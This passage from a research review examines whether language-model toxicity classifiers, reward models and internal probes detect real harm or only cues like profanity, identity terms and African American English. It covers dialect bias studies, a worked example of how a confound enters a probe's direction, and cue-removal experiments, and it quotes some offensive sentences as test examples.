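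| What the models scored | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A better and a worse reply in the same dialect | Machine-translated | All 17 less accurate in AAE, 12 significantly |
| The same reply in both dialects | Machine-translated | All 17 scored SAE higher |
| The same text in both dialects | Human-written | 6 scored SAE higher, 9 AAE higher, 2 neither |
| An AAE and an SAE reply to an AAE prompt | Machine-translated | All 17 scored the SAE reply higher |

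Accuracy in the first row is the share of pairs in which the better reply got the higher score. It fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 in the worst cases, such as from 82% to 75%. The preference for SAE in the second row was large. Depending on the model, the average difference between the two scores was 0.44 to 1.03 times the standard deviation of those differences.

The human-written texts don't confirm this preference. Mire and colleagues point out that tweets without a prompt are unlike the data reward models are trained on, which may distort the scores. The three strongest preferences for AAE all came from chatbots scored by the formula above, so the scoring method may also have affected the results. But the translation could also have caused the preference for SAE in the other collection.

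The study does not separate toxicity from general quality. A reward combines helpfulness, safety and style in one number, and the accuracy table gives one figure per model for all kinds of prompt. The published examples include both unsafe and overcautious choices. After translation, one model preferred a reply that disclosed a partner's phone PIN, and another preferred a flat refusal to a sympathetic answer about a dying dog. If the models simply treated AAE as a sign of danger, they should prefer refusals more often, which would explain the second error but not the first.

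### Whether the translations are African American English

The translated replies in Mire and colleagues' examples contain spellings such as "deh owner of deh device", "uploat" and "ufenize" (for "euthanize"). Human readers would also have trouble with some of these, whatever their attitude to AAE.

The translation also affects long replies more than short ones. In four of the eight errors that Mire and colleagues print, the worse reply was a number, such as "1234", or a brief refusal. The translation rules left these almost unchanged, while the better reply came out full of odd spellings. The reward model may therefore have chosen the only reply still in ordinary English. Eight examples are too few to show how much of the overall fall in accuracy comes from this.

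The dialect model of Blodgett and colleagues gave the better replies an average AAE probability of 0.06 before translation into AAE and only 0.10 after it, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAE texts. The model ignores grammar, so it would not detect some genuine changes, but it should detect common AAE spellings.

AAE speakers had checked the translation rules in earlier work. For each grammar rule, three speakers judged at least 91.4% of the changes acceptable. Linguistics students who speak AAE rated texts changed by the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but 3.01 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues relied on these checks and on a limited reading of their own translations.

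In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue that automatic grammar rules often produce incoherent text, and that respellings such as "dat" for "that" are unsuitable for a study of written AAE. They instead had a language model translate text into AAE, giving it 11 grammatical features with examples and telling it to leave pronunciation alone. Native AAE speakers rated the results 7.97 out of 10 for realism, against 7.62 for an earlier translator of the same type. GPT-4 wrote the source sentences for this test, and they may be easier to translate than real questions or posts.

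Translation can change tone as well. The AAE instruction in Haq and Saldías's study opens with "Yo" and includes the phrase "quick lil' one-sentence response", while the SAE version is a bare command. As printed, the AAE version also contains the scrambled phrase "hit with a me". Haq and Saldías drafted it with a language model and checked it against linguistic descriptions of AAE, but not with native speakers. The risk is greater in a toxicity test, because a translator that associates AAE with slang could add swear words, which would raise the score for a reason unrelated to grammar.

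Hofmann and colleagues note that the web contains "Mock Ebonics", text that parodies AAE speakers, and suggest that models learn prejudice from it. A clumsy translation into AAE may resemble this parody more than anything an AAE speaker would write. If a model responds negatively to such a translation, the cause may be the text's resemblance to racist mockery.

The 2,019 tweet pairs avoid most of these problems because the AAE texts are real tweets that people translated into SAE. But the translators were paid online workers, who may have corrected typing errors or softened the tone as well as changing the dialect. The pairs by Hofmann and colleagues that differ in a single feature are better controlled, though few people speak in isolated phrases such as "she parking". A stronger test would have AAE speakers write both versions of each message and keep any swear words the same.

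### Toxicity or low status

A penalty for AAE need not mean that a model treats the dialect as toxic. The model could associate it with low status, or with stereotypes about Black people, and rudeness could be just one part of that association. It could also react badly to any text that departs from standard spelling and grammar. These explanations predict different results when the meaning stays the same:

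| Explanation | "Rude", "aggressive" | "Stupid", "lazy" | Other low-status dialects | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE counts as toxic | More likely | No change | No penalty | No penalty |
| Low status | More likely | More likely | Similar penalty | Smaller penalty |
| Stereotypes about Black people | More likely | More likely | Smaller penalty for dialects without this association | Smaller penalty |
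| Any departure from SAE | More likely | More likely | Similar penalty | Similar or larger penalty |

The adjective results count against the first explanation. "Rude" is the only adjective that appears in the top five for AAE speakers in all five models that Hofmann and colleagues tested, which fits a link with toxicity. But most of the lists also include "dirty", "ignorant" and "lazy", which have little to do with whether a message offends anyone. For the tweets with matched meanings, the models assigned the writer a low IQ in 65.2% of cases for AAE and 60.5% for SAE. Kondapally and colleagues found that AAE received higher ratings for aggression and lower ones for politeness, but also lower ones for intelligence and articulateness.

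The penalty also appears on exam questions, where toxicity is irrelevant. Zhou, Wan and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in both dialects. On average, accuracy in AAE was about 11 percentage points lower in social science, 10 in the humanities and 7 in science and mathematics. Translation errors may explain part of the gap, since converting questions back into SAE gave 93.7% equivalence in meaning. Lower accuracy could also reflect poor comprehension of AAE rather than bias against the writer. The results do show that a difference between dialects on a toxicity test is not, by itself, evidence of a reaction specific to toxicity.

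Hofmann and colleagues tested the last explanation in the table, a reaction to nonstandard text, by adding random errors to the SAE tweets. The errors shifted GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 towards the 1933 stereotypes by 0.048, about half as much as the AAE tweets did (0.097), even though the garbled text was much harder for the models to predict. An invented error, "he am going", had no significant effect. So a reaction to nonstandard text may explain some of the penalty, but not all of it.

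Their comparison with other dialects is less conclusive. In translated stories, the average shift was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, and the last was not significant. This fits stereotypes about Black people better than a general bias against dialects. But RoBERTa's shift was almost as large for Indian English (0.046) as for AAE (0.053), and T5 showed no significant effect for any of the three. The test also measures only stereotypes about African Americans, so it would miss other biases a model might have against speakers of Indian English.

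Abdullah and Orji avoided that limitation by using positive and negative adjectives to describe tenants, neighbours and roommates. They gave ten open-weight models 260 messages in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, a widely spoken variety that many people dismiss as broken English. All ten models associated both AAE and Pidgin with more negative adjectives than SAE, and Pidgin did worst overall. AAE and Pidgin drew different negative stereotypes, so the models did not treat them as interchangeable examples of bad English.

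Nigerian Standard English, which has official prestige, did better than SAE when the models assessed tenants, but worse in closer relationships. Nationality and race are the same for both Nigerian varieties, so the difference between their results suggests that status affects the models' assessments. Race or nationality may explain why the prestigious variety still did worse in closer relationships. Although two native speakers of Nigerian English checked the Nigerian versions, a language model wrote them, so the results may partly reflect how that model imitates Nigerian writing.

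The best explanation of these results is that the models broadly associate AAE with low status and with stereotypes about Black people, including rudeness and aggression. This conclusion applies to language models that describe or rate speakers. A classifier trained only to predict toxicity labels could have learned a narrower association, because its training doesn't reward predicting laziness or a low IQ. Researchers could test this by giving the same pairs to a toxicity classifier and to a model that rates competence, and checking whether the pairs with the largest gap in toxicity also have the largest gap in competence.

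## Probes and circuits: what the toxicity signal inside a model consists of

The dialect tests compare a model's outputs for different texts. A probe computes its score from the model's internal representations, so it could find a signal for harm that doesn't appear in the outputs. But a probe, like a classifier, learns from labelled texts, so profanity or identity terms can affect it in the same way.

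### How a confound enters a toxicity direction

The easiest way to get a toxicity direction is to subtract the average representation of the non-toxic texts from that of the toxic ones. An invented example shows what happens when toxic texts also tend to contain swear words. Suppose that harm adds a vector u_H to a text's representation, and profanity adds 2u_P. Both u_H and u_P have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other. Every toxic text is harmful, and 80% of them are profane. No non-toxic text is harmful, but 5% are profane. If everything else averages out, then

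average toxic text = u_H + 0.8 × 2u_P = u_H + 1.6u_P

average non-toxic text = 0.05 × 2u_P = 0.1u_P

direction = u_H + 1.5u_P

A text's score is the dot product of its representation with this direction. Harm adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the score, and profanity adds 2 × 1.5 = 3.

| Kind of text | Example | Score | Correct label | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain | "My foot hurts" | 0 | Non-toxic | Non-toxic |
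| Hateful, plain | "Muslims belong in a zoo" | 1 | Toxic | Non-toxic |
| Harmless, profane | "My foot fucking hurts" | 3 | Non-toxic | Toxic |
| Hateful, profane | "What is it with you fucking women?" | 4 | Toxic | Toxic |

The average score is 3.4 for toxic texts and 0.15 for non-toxic ones. A common threshold is the midpoint between these averages, here 1.775. With this threshold, the probe misclassifies both harmless profanity and polite hate. Its accuracy still looks good because it correctly classifies 80% of the toxic texts and 95% of the non-toxic ones, or 87.5% overall if the two classes are equally large. On a test set with only harmless profanity and polite hate, its accuracy would be 0%.

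Yet the model in this example represents harm perfectly. Every harmful text scores 1 along u_H and every other text scores 0, so a probe with that direction would make no errors on the same data. A confounded probe therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a representation of harm. Nor does high accuracy prove that it has one, because if harm added nothing to the representation, the probe's direction would be 1.5u_P and its accuracy would still be 87.5%.

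The same calculation works for other numbers. Let h_T and h_N be the shares of toxic and non-toxic texts that are harmful, and p_T and p_N the shares that are profane. If harm adds a vector of length a and profanity one of length b, then

direction = a(h_T − h_N)u_H + b(p_T − p_N)u_P

Harm raises a text's score by a²(h_T − h_N), and profanity raises it by b²(p_T − p_N). The lengths a and b are squared because each affects both the probe's direction and the text's representation. If profanity added u_P instead of 2u_P, harmless profanity would score 0.75, polite hate would score 1, and the midpoint would be about 0.82. The probe would then classify all four kinds of text correctly, even with the same labels and share of swearing. So the result depends on how strongly the model represents each property as well as on the data.

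Dialect features and identity terms can enter the direction in the same way, but a rare word has little influence on an average. Based on figures from Dixon and colleagues, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic training comments and about 0.2% of the others. If the word added a vector of length 2, it would raise the score by only 0.11. A classifier trained to reduce its errors can still give the word a large weight, because more than half of the comments containing it were toxic.

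### Swear words near the direction

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to detect toxic comments from the last layer's vectors in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, averaged over all tokens. They trained it on 90% of a Jigsaw dataset of 561,808 comments, and it was 94% accurate on the rest. If toxic comments are as rare in this dataset as in Dixon and colleagues' test set, where they made up 9.6%, calling every comment non-toxic would already be right about 90% of the time.

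To interpret the direction, Lee and colleagues compared it with the model's vocabulary. When GPT-2 chooses the next token, it gives each token w in its vocabulary a score of roughly

e_w · x

where x is the last layer's representation and e_w is a vector that belongs to the token. The tokens with the largest dot product with a direction are the ones that the direction makes more likely. For the toxicity probe, five of the six tokens that Lee and colleagues print are swear words or sexual insults. (The sixth is "holes".)

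They then searched the model's weights for vectors similar to the probe's direction. Each of GPT-2's 24 layers has 4,096 neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the representation, in proportion to its activity. Of the 128 neuron vectors closest to the probe's direction, some correspond to swear words. Others correspond to words of contempt, such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", or "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". These vectors therefore cover more than profanity, though the words are still typical of open insults.

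Subtracting these vectors from the last layer made the model's output less toxic. Lee and colleagues used 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic continuations and scored the results with Perspective. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245 when they subtracted the probe's direction, and to 0.305 when they subtracted the vector of a single neuron. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

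This drop shows that the direction affects which words the model writes, but a direction for swear words would have the same effect. Subtracting α times a direction W changes a token's score to

e_w · x − α(e_w · W)

Swear words have the largest dot products with W, so subtracting W lowers their logits the most. In one example, GPT-2 continued "Holy" with a swear word before the subtraction and with "Cow" after it. Neither version harms anyone, but Perspective presumably gives the second a lower score.

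In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of probe on GPT-2 medium and the newer Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. All four probes were more than 91% accurate. Most of the tokens the paper lists near the probes' directions are again swear words, although three of the six for Llama are unrelated fragments such as "kommen". Subtracting the directions also lowered Detoxify's toxicity scores, for example from 0.496 to 0.335 for Llama. Yang and colleagues treat this as validation that the probes represent toxicity.

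The argument is reasonable if toxicity means what Jigsaw's raters labelled, but it is circular as evidence that the model represents harm. In the invented example, both u_P and the confounded direction u_H + 1.5u_P would probably lie close to swear words in the vocabulary, and subtracting either would remove swear words from the output. Detoxify and Perspective would then give lower toxicity scores, because both respond strongly to swearing. The better direction, u_H, might even fail the vocabulary check. No single token means that a group of people belongs in a zoo, so the tokens nearest to a direction for harm could look like a random list.

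Yang and colleagues' other results suggest that swear-word neurons are only a small part of what makes these models' output toxic, especially in the newer models. They trained each model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations to make the preferred one, here the non-toxic one, more likely. Then, in the original model, they set selected neurons to their average activity after DPO. In GPT-2 medium, changing the 59 neurons associated with offensive tokens produced 19.7% of the reduction in toxicity that DPO had achieved. In the three newer models, it produced less than 2%. Changing the 256 neurons closest to each probe's direction produced between 2.5% and 24%. The rest of the reduction came from small shifts across many neurons.

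### The features behind a probe's score

The tokens near a direction show how it affects the model's output, but not which properties of a text produce a high score. To find those properties, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced a probe's score back through the network in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They used a transcoder, a second network that approximates the neurons of each layer with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to a recognizable kind of text. For a given text, the researchers can treat the rest of the computation as linear and calculate how much each feature contributes to the probe's score. Earlier studies had used this method to explain which token a model predicts next.

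Palit and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each layer, they computed a difference of means from the last token's representation, using 5,000 toxic sentences and 5,000 non-toxic ones. They then examined the features behind Gemma's scores on 100 prompts. Two features from the first layer predicted the score best:

- **Insults to intelligence.** One feature responds to derogatory words about people's mental capacity.
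- **Expletives and slurs.** The other responds to strong swear words and slurs aimed at someone.

Each was present in about half of the prompts, and either one shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points. A simple model given only which features were present for a prompt predicted the probe's scores well, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. Palit and colleagues conclude that the probe relies on a concentrated circuit based on words. This reading is reasonable because the language model has done little to combine words into a meaning by the first layer.

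The "expletive" feature may respond to informal or opinionated writing in general, not only to swearing. It was also active in 87 of 100 film reviews, more than would usually contain swearing, and about equally active in positive and negative ones. A middle-layer feature that responds to context suggesting harm also contributed to the probe's score, while several features that respond to neutral, factual language lowered it. The probe may therefore measure tone as well as individual words.

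Palit and colleagues tested whether the features cause the probe's score. They removed groups of these features from Gemma on 50 prompts and recorded the score and the model's most likely next token.

| Features removed | Approximate number | Probe's score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 102.52 | 0% |
| Those that contribute only to the probe's score | 190 | 41.28 | 0% |
| Those that contribute only to the next token | 347 | 101.82 | 100% |
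| Those that contribute to both | 166 | 36.50 | 38% |

Removing the 190 features that contribute only to the probe cut its score by 60%. Palit and colleagues did not remove the two word features on their own, so it's unclear how much of the drop those two caused. Some drop was to be expected, since the 190 features had been selected for their contribution to the score.

The last column is more surprising, because removing most of the signal that the probe measures never changed the next token. The probe found information that the model doesn't appear to be using at that moment. But this tests only one token, and the same change might affect a longer reply, or a reply to a question about whether the text is offensive. In Llama, removing the probe's own features also lowered the score without changing the next token, but removing the features that contribute to both raised the score from 0.43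 to 0.67, so the pattern is less clear there.

### Training pairs that differ in wording

The data behind this probe is a more basic problem. The sentences come from ParaDetox, which pairs toxic sentences with detoxified versions. Palit and colleagues say that both sentences in each pair have the same topic, so the probe cannot rely on topical keywords and "strictly isolates the latent intent to harm".

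The pairs rule out topic as an explanation, but they probably make the problem with wording worse. A detoxified sentence is supposed to express the original's content more politely. If someone rewrites "Get the fuck out of our country" as "Please leave our country", the hostility remains, but the second sentence counts as non-toxic. In a pair that differs only in a swear word, such as the two sentences about a hurting foot, neither sentence is harmful.

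In the formula, such pairs make h_T − h_N small and p_T − p_N large. If every rewrite preserved the harm and removed the profanity, the direction would be 2u_P, however well the model represented harm. Real rewrites probably remove some harm too, because when someone is called an idiot, the insult is mostly the word itself. This would fit the feature for insults to intelligence. But ParaDetox's training pairs favour a lexical probe, so finding word features in a probe trained on them is weak evidence that the model's own representation of harm is lexical.

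Palit and colleagues also measured accuracy with a different direction from the one whose features they traced. They report 90.0% for Gemma and 90.9% for Llama at the layers they selected. The direction they used for these measurements was the difference of means, corrected to give less weight to properties that vary a lot among texts with the same label. In the invented example, profanity varies within both classes, while harm doesn't. If each representation also contained random noise with a variance of 0.1 in every direction, this correction would reduce the weight on profanity from 1.5 to about 0.3. The average scores of all four kinds of text would then fall on the correct side of the midpoint. Palit and colleagues traced the features of the uncorrected direction, which may be more lexical than the corrected one.

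### Hostile text without profanity

Almost none of the statements in ToxiGen, the machine-generated collection about minority groups, contain profanity or slurs, and each group appears about equally often in toxic and benign statements, so neither swear words nor group names can contribute much to a direction computed from this dataset. If human raters' judgements stand in for harm, h_T − h_N is about 0.63 for the ordinary statements, because the raters found 67.7% of those labelled toxic and at most 4.8% of those labelled benign to be toxic. The noisy labels make the harm component of the direction smaller but don't add a profanity component.

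Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, used ToxiGen to study how training data affects a model's representations. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model, on filtered web pages from C4, adding text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so differences between the versions should come from the added posts.

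They then trained a probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, using 8,960 ToxiGen statements with human labels. On average, probes were more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the model trained without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The model trained with 4chan data also had more heads with especially accurate probes.

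Better recognition of swear words can't explain this gain, since ToxiGen's statements contain hardly any. The gain is therefore better evidence of a signal beyond profanity than high accuracy on Jigsaw comments is. But it is small on average, and it may not come from better recognition of harm. ToxiGen's toxic statements imitate hate forums, and a model that has read millions of 4chan posts should be better at recognizing the style and favourite topics of such forums, even if it doesn't recognize the harm the statements do to people.

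Li and colleagues explain the gain by what they call entanglement. A network has to represent more properties than it has dimensions, so the directions for different properties overlap. They measure a property's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other,

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|

where v_i and v_j are the directions of two different properties, each with length 1. In a toy network with 12 properties and only four dimensions, a property that was rare in training overlapped more with the others, and the overlap shrank as its examples became more common. Filtering toxic text out of the training data might therefore leave a model with a direction for toxicity that also responds to unrelated things. For Olmo, Li and colleagues measured the probes' accuracy and not the overlap itself.

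Overlap would also be a problem in the invented example, which assumed that u_H and u_P are at right angles. If their dot product were 0.5, profanity would add 2 × 0.5 = 1 to a score along u_H, as much as harm does. Even a probe that used the model's true direction for harm would then give harmless profanity and polite hate the same score. A better-fitted probe could still separate them by subtracting part of u_P from that direction.

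Li and colleagues also trained separate probes on Jigsaw comments and looked at the 50 tokens nearest to each direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model trained without 4chan data and 11 for the model trained with it, and they take this as further evidence that the second model understands toxicity better. They don't state which tokens they counted, and neither list has many obvious candidates. The first includes "hate" and "fool" but also "Gay", and the second includes "stupid" and "worst" but also "Jew" and "Jews". If the 11 include names of groups, they counted a confusion of identity with harm as evidence of understanding. The difference between 6 and 11 is weak evidence in any case, because both lists consist mostly of fragments and unrelated words, such as "helm" and "nearby".

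One attempt to find a usable direction in ToxiGen failed. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, mainly studied how models represent true and false statements. They looked for concept cones, which are sets of several directions that each change a model's behaviour in the same way, as do their combinations with positive weights. In an appendix, they tried to extend the method to toxicity and began with two single directions:

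- **Difference of means on ToxiGen.** After they removed this direction, the model no longer refused outright, but it still didn't produce toxic text.
- **Difference between two models.** This direction came from comparing a model that generates toxic output with one that doesn't. Removing it made the output unintelligible.

Yu and colleagues concluded that they had found no valid linear direction for toxicity and therefore could not build a cone. A probe might still be able to classify ToxiGen statements, but they did not test this. They required a direction to control what the model does, which is stricter than requiring it to classify statements. This requirement is also odd for toxicity, because removing a representation of toxicity would not necessarily make a model write toxic text. The weaker refusals suggest that the first direction had more to do with how the model responds to offensive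 material. Their search also failed for sentiment, although earlier work they cite had found a linear direction for it, so the method may be part of the problem.

### Layers and kinds of toxicity

A single toxicity score combines swearing, insults, threats and attacks on groups, and a model may represent some of these better than others. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared six scores from Perspective: general toxicity, profanity, insult, sexually explicit language, identity attack and threat. It used 22,000 text openings and their continuations from a standard collection for testing toxic output.

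They first measured how much each score depends on single words. For every text opening, they had Perspective score the whole text and each of its words separately, and calculated

word sensitivity = score of the most toxic word − score of the whole text

If a text scores 0.4 and its worst word scores 0.9 by itself, the sensitivity is 0.5. On average, sensitivity was positive for general toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit language. It was around zero or negative for insults, identity attacks and threats, which depend more on how the words are combined.

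Waldis and colleagues then trained linear probes at each layer to predict the scores from the average of a text's token vectors. They measured how strongly a layer encodes a kind of toxicity by the correlation between predicted and actual scores. Across six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the correlation for the toxicity of the input reached 0.83. It peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined. Threats were encoded more weakly than general toxicity. The correlation peaked early for sexually explicit language and later, at about layer 7, for identity attacks.

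This pattern fits a signal that starts with individual words. In the early layers, a token's vector still depends mostly on the token itself, so the average over a text is close to a list of its words. A probe can predict profanity from such a list, but detecting a threat usually requires more context. Palit and colleagues' first-layer features also suggest that the signal starts with words, although the score they measured rose most steeply much later, at layer 22. Both results can hold because information can be present from the start without lying along a particular direction until later.

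The weaker result for threats may also be due to the data, where the average threat score was only 0.04, compared with 0.19 for general toxicity. With so few clear threats, a probe has less to learn from, and correlations tend to be lower when scores vary little. So the weaker correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the models represent threats badly.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthened the encoding of the input's toxicity. The change was larger for the kinds of toxicity that depend less on single words, especially threats and insults. The rarity of threats can't explain the increase, because the texts and their Perspective scores were the same before and after tuning. This is some of the better evidence that models encode more about hostile text than its vocabulary.

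However, all of these probes learned to predict Perspective's scores, so a perfect probe would reproduce Perspective's mistakes. The identity attack score is a particular concern because it was often high for HateCheck's positive statements about groups. A model that appears to encode "identity attack" strongly may therefore be partly encoding identity terms.

Waldis and colleagues also tested whether the encoded information affects what a model writes. They skipped layers 2 to 10 of the pre-trained OLMo model, one at a time, and measured the highest toxicity among several continuations of each text. This maximum rose by 2.0 points on average and by 6.2 points without layer 7. The rise reached 16.0 points for profanity but was small for threats. They conclude that information about the input's toxicity helps the model write less toxic text. But skipping a layer also removes everything else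 it does, so the model might write more swear words for reasons unrelated to recognizing toxicity in the input.

### What control tasks can rule out

The usual safeguard against misleading probes is a control task, which Waldis and colleagues take from Hewitt and Liang (2019). Researchers train the same kind of probe on the same representations, but with random labels. A probe can predict random labels only by memorizing them, so high accuracy on this task means the probe is powerful enough to find patterns that the model doesn't represent. The difference between accuracy on real and random labels is called selectivity. Waldis and colleagues confirmed their results with this check and another based on how compactly a probe can describe the labels.

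Control tasks rule out memorization, but they don't detect confounds. The probe in the invented example would do badly on random labels and well on the real ones, so its selectivity would be high, but it would still misclassify all polite hate and all harmless profanity. It would be a mistake to call the signal it finds harm, because what the representation encodes, and the probe detects, is profanity.

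To detect a confound, researchers need texts that contain either the confound or harm without the other. The four kinds of sentence from the word-level tests would work for probes as well as for classifiers. Researchers could check how often a polite hateful sentence scores higher than a harmless profane one. In the invented example, it would never score higher along u_H + 1.5u_P but always would along u_H. Researchers could also train on data in which toxic and non-toxic texts are equally often profane. This makes p_T − p_N zero, which removes profanity from a difference of means as long as profane texts add the same vector in both classes.

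The same approach would work for dialect. The probe studies by Lee, Yang, Li, Waldis, Palit and their colleagues did not compare scores for the same message in AAE and SAE, so their results don't show whether these directions respond to who is speaking. Such a comparison could use Hofmann and colleagues' pairs of tweets, or short pairs that differ only in grammar, such as "She is a teacher" and "She a teacher".

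The existing results come from fairly small models, which limits how far they apply. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters. Li and colleagues and Palit and colleagues studied models with 1 or 2 billion, and Waldis and colleagues studied models with 7 or 8 billion. The largest model in Yu and colleagues' main experiments has 14 billion. The leading commercial systems of 2026 are probably much larger, and outside researchers can't probe them because their developers don't release the weights. A larger model may have a more distinct representation of harm, as Sabadin and colleagues' results for two sizes of guard model suggest, but a probe trained on confounded labels could still miss it.

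## Removing dialect or word cues: what happens to toxicity detection

Researchers can test whether a classifier or probe detects harm, profanity or a mixture of the two by removing a suspected cue and measuring toxicity detection again. They have removed cues from texts, training labels and models' representations.

### What a removal can show

In the invented example of the previous section, harm adds u_H to a text's representation, profanity adds 2u_P, and the difference of means gives a probe that is 87.5% accurate. If researchers removed u_P from every representation and fitted a new probe, only u_H would remain, and the new probe would classify every text correctly. If harm had added nothing to the representation, the new probe would have nothing useful left to use, and its accuracy would fall to 50%. The original probe is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy can't show whether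 the representations encode harm, but removing u_P can.

If a model still detects toxicity after a cue is removed, it must have had other information about the label. That information may not be about harm, because another confound, such as identity terms, could also predict the label. A sharp drop in detection is harder to interpret, because the model may have relied entirely on the cue, or removing the cue may also have removed information about harm. For example, deleting "Muslims" from "Muslims belong in a zoo" removes both an identity term and the target of the attack.

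The test labels can also be misleading. If annotators labeled harmless tweets toxic because they contained swearing, a classifier that learns to ignore swearing will lose accuracy on those tweets, even if it now detects harm better.

### Identity terms in hate speech classifiers

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, compared deleting identity terms with a milder method. They trained BERT classifiers on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. For Gab, they chose 25 identity terms, such as "muslim" and "black", from the words that a simple classifier weighted most heavily. They used 10 of these for Stormfront. To measure false alarms, they collected New York Times articles containing these terms and assumed that the articles had no hateful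 content outside quotations.

The milder method penalizes a classifier during training if an identity term raises or lowers the hate score by itself. To measure a term's importance, Kennedy and colleagues mask it and record how much the score changes, while a language model varies the words around it:

φ(w) = average over contexts of [score with w − score without w]

Training then minimizes

classification error + α · Σ φ(w)²

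where the sum covers the identity terms in a post and α sets the strength of the penalty. Since φ is an average over many contexts, the classifier can still react to a particular combination, such as a group's name next to "belong in a zoo".

The table gives averages over ten training runs. F1 combines the share of hateful posts a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

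| Training | F1, Gab | News articles left unflagged | F1, Stormfront | News articles left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8% | 55.4 | 92.3% |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% | 54.6 | 92.5% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 83.2% | 55.6 | 93.9% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 90.1% | 55.0 | 95.4% |

Without the identity terms, the Gab classifier kept most of its F1 score, so it must have used other information too. It found 60.1% of the hateful posts, down from 66.8%. The strong penalty prevented as many false alarms as deletion did but lowered F1 less, which suggests that deletion removed some real information about who a post attacks. The evidence is not very firm, because F1 had a standard deviation of about 3 points across runs.

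The words that most influenced the classifier also changed. Before the penalty, the top 20 included slurs, "mosques", "jews" and "islam". It also included "nitrous" and "niro", probably because BERT splits rare words into fragments and these two share a fragment with a slur. After the penalty, the list included "traitor", "poisoned", "infection" and "rotting", which fit dehumanizing descriptions of a group, but it also included "alive" and "stayed", and a slur remained at the top.

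### Swear words in toxicity classifiers

Zhou and colleagues tested several ways of making a classifier rely less on identity terms, potentially offensive words for minorities and other profanity. They trained RoBERTa, a neural language model similar to BERT, on the Founta tweets, using three methods:

- **Ensemble training.** A simple classifier that only counts listed words trains together with the full one. The simple classifier already predicts whatever those words can predict, so the full one gains little by learning the same thing. The researchers then discard the simple classifier.
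- **AFLite.** This method discards tweets that simple linear classifiers label correctly, because shortcuts may be enough to classify them.
- **DataMaps.** This method sorts tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard ones, according to how confident a model is in the correct label during training and how much that confidence varies.

AFLite and DataMaps each kept a third of the training tweets. The last three columns in the table show false positive rates for tweets containing each kind of word.

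| Training | Accuracy | Identity terms | Potentially offensive words for minorities | Other profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 94.2% | 10.2% | 85.7% | 64.7% |
| Ensemble, other profanity | 89.7% | 14.0% | 85.7% | 43.7% |
| Ensemble, all three kinds | 90.4% | 11.2% | 71.4% | 44.6% |
| Random third | 94.1% | 9.3% | 83.3% | 67.2% |
| AFLite third | 93.9% | 11.3% | 85.7% | 68.0% |
| Ambiguous third | 94.3% | 7.4% | 85.7% | 64.4% |
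| Hard third | 94.5% | 6.3% | 85.7% | 62.0% |
| Easy third | 94.0% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 60.3% |

Ensemble training reduced false alarms on profanity by about a third but lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the listed words are essential for good performance. The labels make this almost inevitable. The original classifier's F1 score and false positive rate imply that at least 92% of the test tweets with profanity are labelled toxic, so a classifier that gives swearing less weight will disagree with many labels. Some of those labels are wrong. For example, Zhou and colleagues list the tweet "I wish I wasn't so annoying like I even piss myself off" as an annotation error.

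The fourth column gives almost no information. Its percentages and the corresponding F1 scores are consistent with a test set that has only 14 non-toxic tweets of this kind, so the apparent improvement from 85.7% to 71.4% would be a difference of two tweets.

Filtering had small and sometimes puzzling effects. Keeping only the easy third of the training data raised the correlation between profanity and the toxic label from 0.67 to 0.77, yet the resulting classifier made slightly fewer false alarms on profanity than one trained on all the data. Keeping only the hard third lowered the correlation to 0.58 and gave a similar result, so here too the correlation predicted a classifier's errors poorly.

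Zhou and colleagues also used 3,000 handwritten sentences from an earlier study, of which 300 are toxic but contain hardly any profanity, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell". These 300 are a better test of what a classifier can detect when it relies less on swearing. Ensemble training improved detection of these sentences but filtering did not, although the filtered datasets were also much smaller. None of the classifiers did well. Reducing a classifier's reliance on profanity evidently isn't enough for it to recognize hostility expressed without swearing, perhaps because the Founta tweets contain too few examples.

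### Relabelling tweets through a translation

Dialect was harder to remove than profanity. For the ensemble method, Zhou and colleagues gave the simple classifier dialect probabilities from Blodgett and colleagues' model instead of word counts. They also tried changing labels by having GPT-3 translate AAE tweets into white-aligned English, after showing it four example translations. If annotators had labeled an AAE tweet toxic but a classifier labeled its translation non-toxic, the researchers changed the tweet's label to non-toxic. They relabeled 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets in the training data. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%.

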